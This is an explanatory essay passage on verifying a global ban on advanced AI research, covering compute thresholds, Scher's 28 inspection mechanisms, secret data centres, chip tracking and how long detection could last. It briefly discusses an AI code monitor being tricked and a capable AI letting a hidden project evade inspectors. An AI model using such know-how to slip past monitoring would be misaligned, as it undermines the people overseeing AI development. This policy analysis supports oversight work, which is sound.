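Finding a better training method may take only a few chips, whereas enriching uranium requires a plant. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Under the draft treaty, monitoring starts above sixteen H100s, so much of the research it forbids could be done on equipment that anyone may lawfully keep.

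Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. Researchers who want to know whether a method will improve the most advanced models therefore eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to notice. Few people have the necessary skills, too. Scher puts the number at thousands or tens of thousands, which is small enough for governments to know who most of them are.

His catalogue contains 28 mechanisms for checking that researchers obey a ban. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for stopping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. So 17 of the 28 apply only to organisations or chips that inspectors already know about. Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense.

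Inspectors could watch a declared organisation quite closely. Auditors could work there full-time, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read the organisation's code and alert a person only if it found something suspicious, which would protect commercial secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the system was reading all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

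One mechanism uses monitored chips to expose research done elsewhere. A group that discovered a better training method on a few hidden chips would probably want a large cluster to use it. If all large clusters are monitored, inspectors can compare the code running on them with the methods known before the ban. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. This check fails if the group has a large secret cluster of its own, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

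Inspectors would also have to decide which research is forbidden. A hospital's researchers might improve a program for reading scans with a technique that also improves general-purpose AI. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish harmless work from dangerous work. The inspectors who visited Russian biological sites had the same difficulty. A broad definition would be easier to enforce but would stop more useful research.

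The strictest mechanisms would heavily burden people who had done nothing wrong. They include monitoring software on researchers' computers, secured offices that ban personal phones, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. Researchers who resented this treatment might also be less willing to report a colleague, and the system depends heavily on such reports.

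### What a hidden project would lose

A hidden AI project would struggle to recruit, because most of the best researchers would refuse to join. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a ban would not stop everyone. It argues that progress would still be slower if those who continued lost their funding and the help of law-abiding colleagues. A state could replace the funding, as the Soviet Union did, and could order its own scientists to take part, but recruiting foreigners would be harder.

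The project would also be short of chips. If inspectors tracked new production, the project would have only the chips it had hidden or smuggled, and could not easily replace those that failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips might remain untraced. Even with all of them, the project would have about a twentieth of the world's current stock. Building a secret factory for advanced chips would be harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today.

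The loss of shared knowledge is harder to estimate. AI companies now learn from one another's papers, published models and former staff. A halt would end much of this exchange, and a hidden group would have to find and correct its own mistakes. But AI research depends less on unwritten skill than biology does, because someone who copies a computer program gets the entire procedure. A hidden project could also still use anything made public before the halt.

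These losses would matter less if AI systems took over the research. Scher points out that most AI research currently needs both human experts and compute, but that a sufficiently capable AI would leave compute as the only requirement. A hidden project with such a system would need few recruits, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers. A halt would therefore be much harder to check if it began after companies had built an AI able to do most of this work, unless governments also kept that AI away from hidden projects.

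### How long inspectors could keep up

If forbidden research continued at its present pace, hidden projects would soon become harder to find. If efficiency triples each year, the number of chips needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years. A project that once needed 100,000 H100s would then need only 10,000, and Koopmanschap and Barten think detection becomes much harder below that size.

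A ban that stopped most research would lengthen this period, though nobody knows by how much. Suppose a tenth of the research effort survived and the exponential rate of progress also fell to a tenth. Training efficiency would then improve by about 12% a year, and the tenfold fall would take about twenty-one years. Progress may slow less than this, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work. If a tenth of the effort still produced 30% of the usual rate of progress, the period would be about seven years. A single discovery as important as the transformer could eliminate most of the period at once.

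The starting assumption behind these periods is that a project needs 100,000 chips, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. MIRI's researchers cite this uncertainty as a reason to set the legal limit low. If the requirement were already close to 10,000 H100s, a determined state might be able to hide a large enough project from the first day.

Inspectors would also get better at finding hidden projects. Governments could use the first years of a halt to trace missing chips, install better monitoring equipment and recruit informants, so a project that escaped notice in the first year might be found in the fifth. MIRI's researchers want a halt that can last for decades, because they don't know how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. On these figures, inspectors could verify a halt for that long only if it began while dangerous training still needed very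 large sites, and the ban on research stopped nearly everyone.
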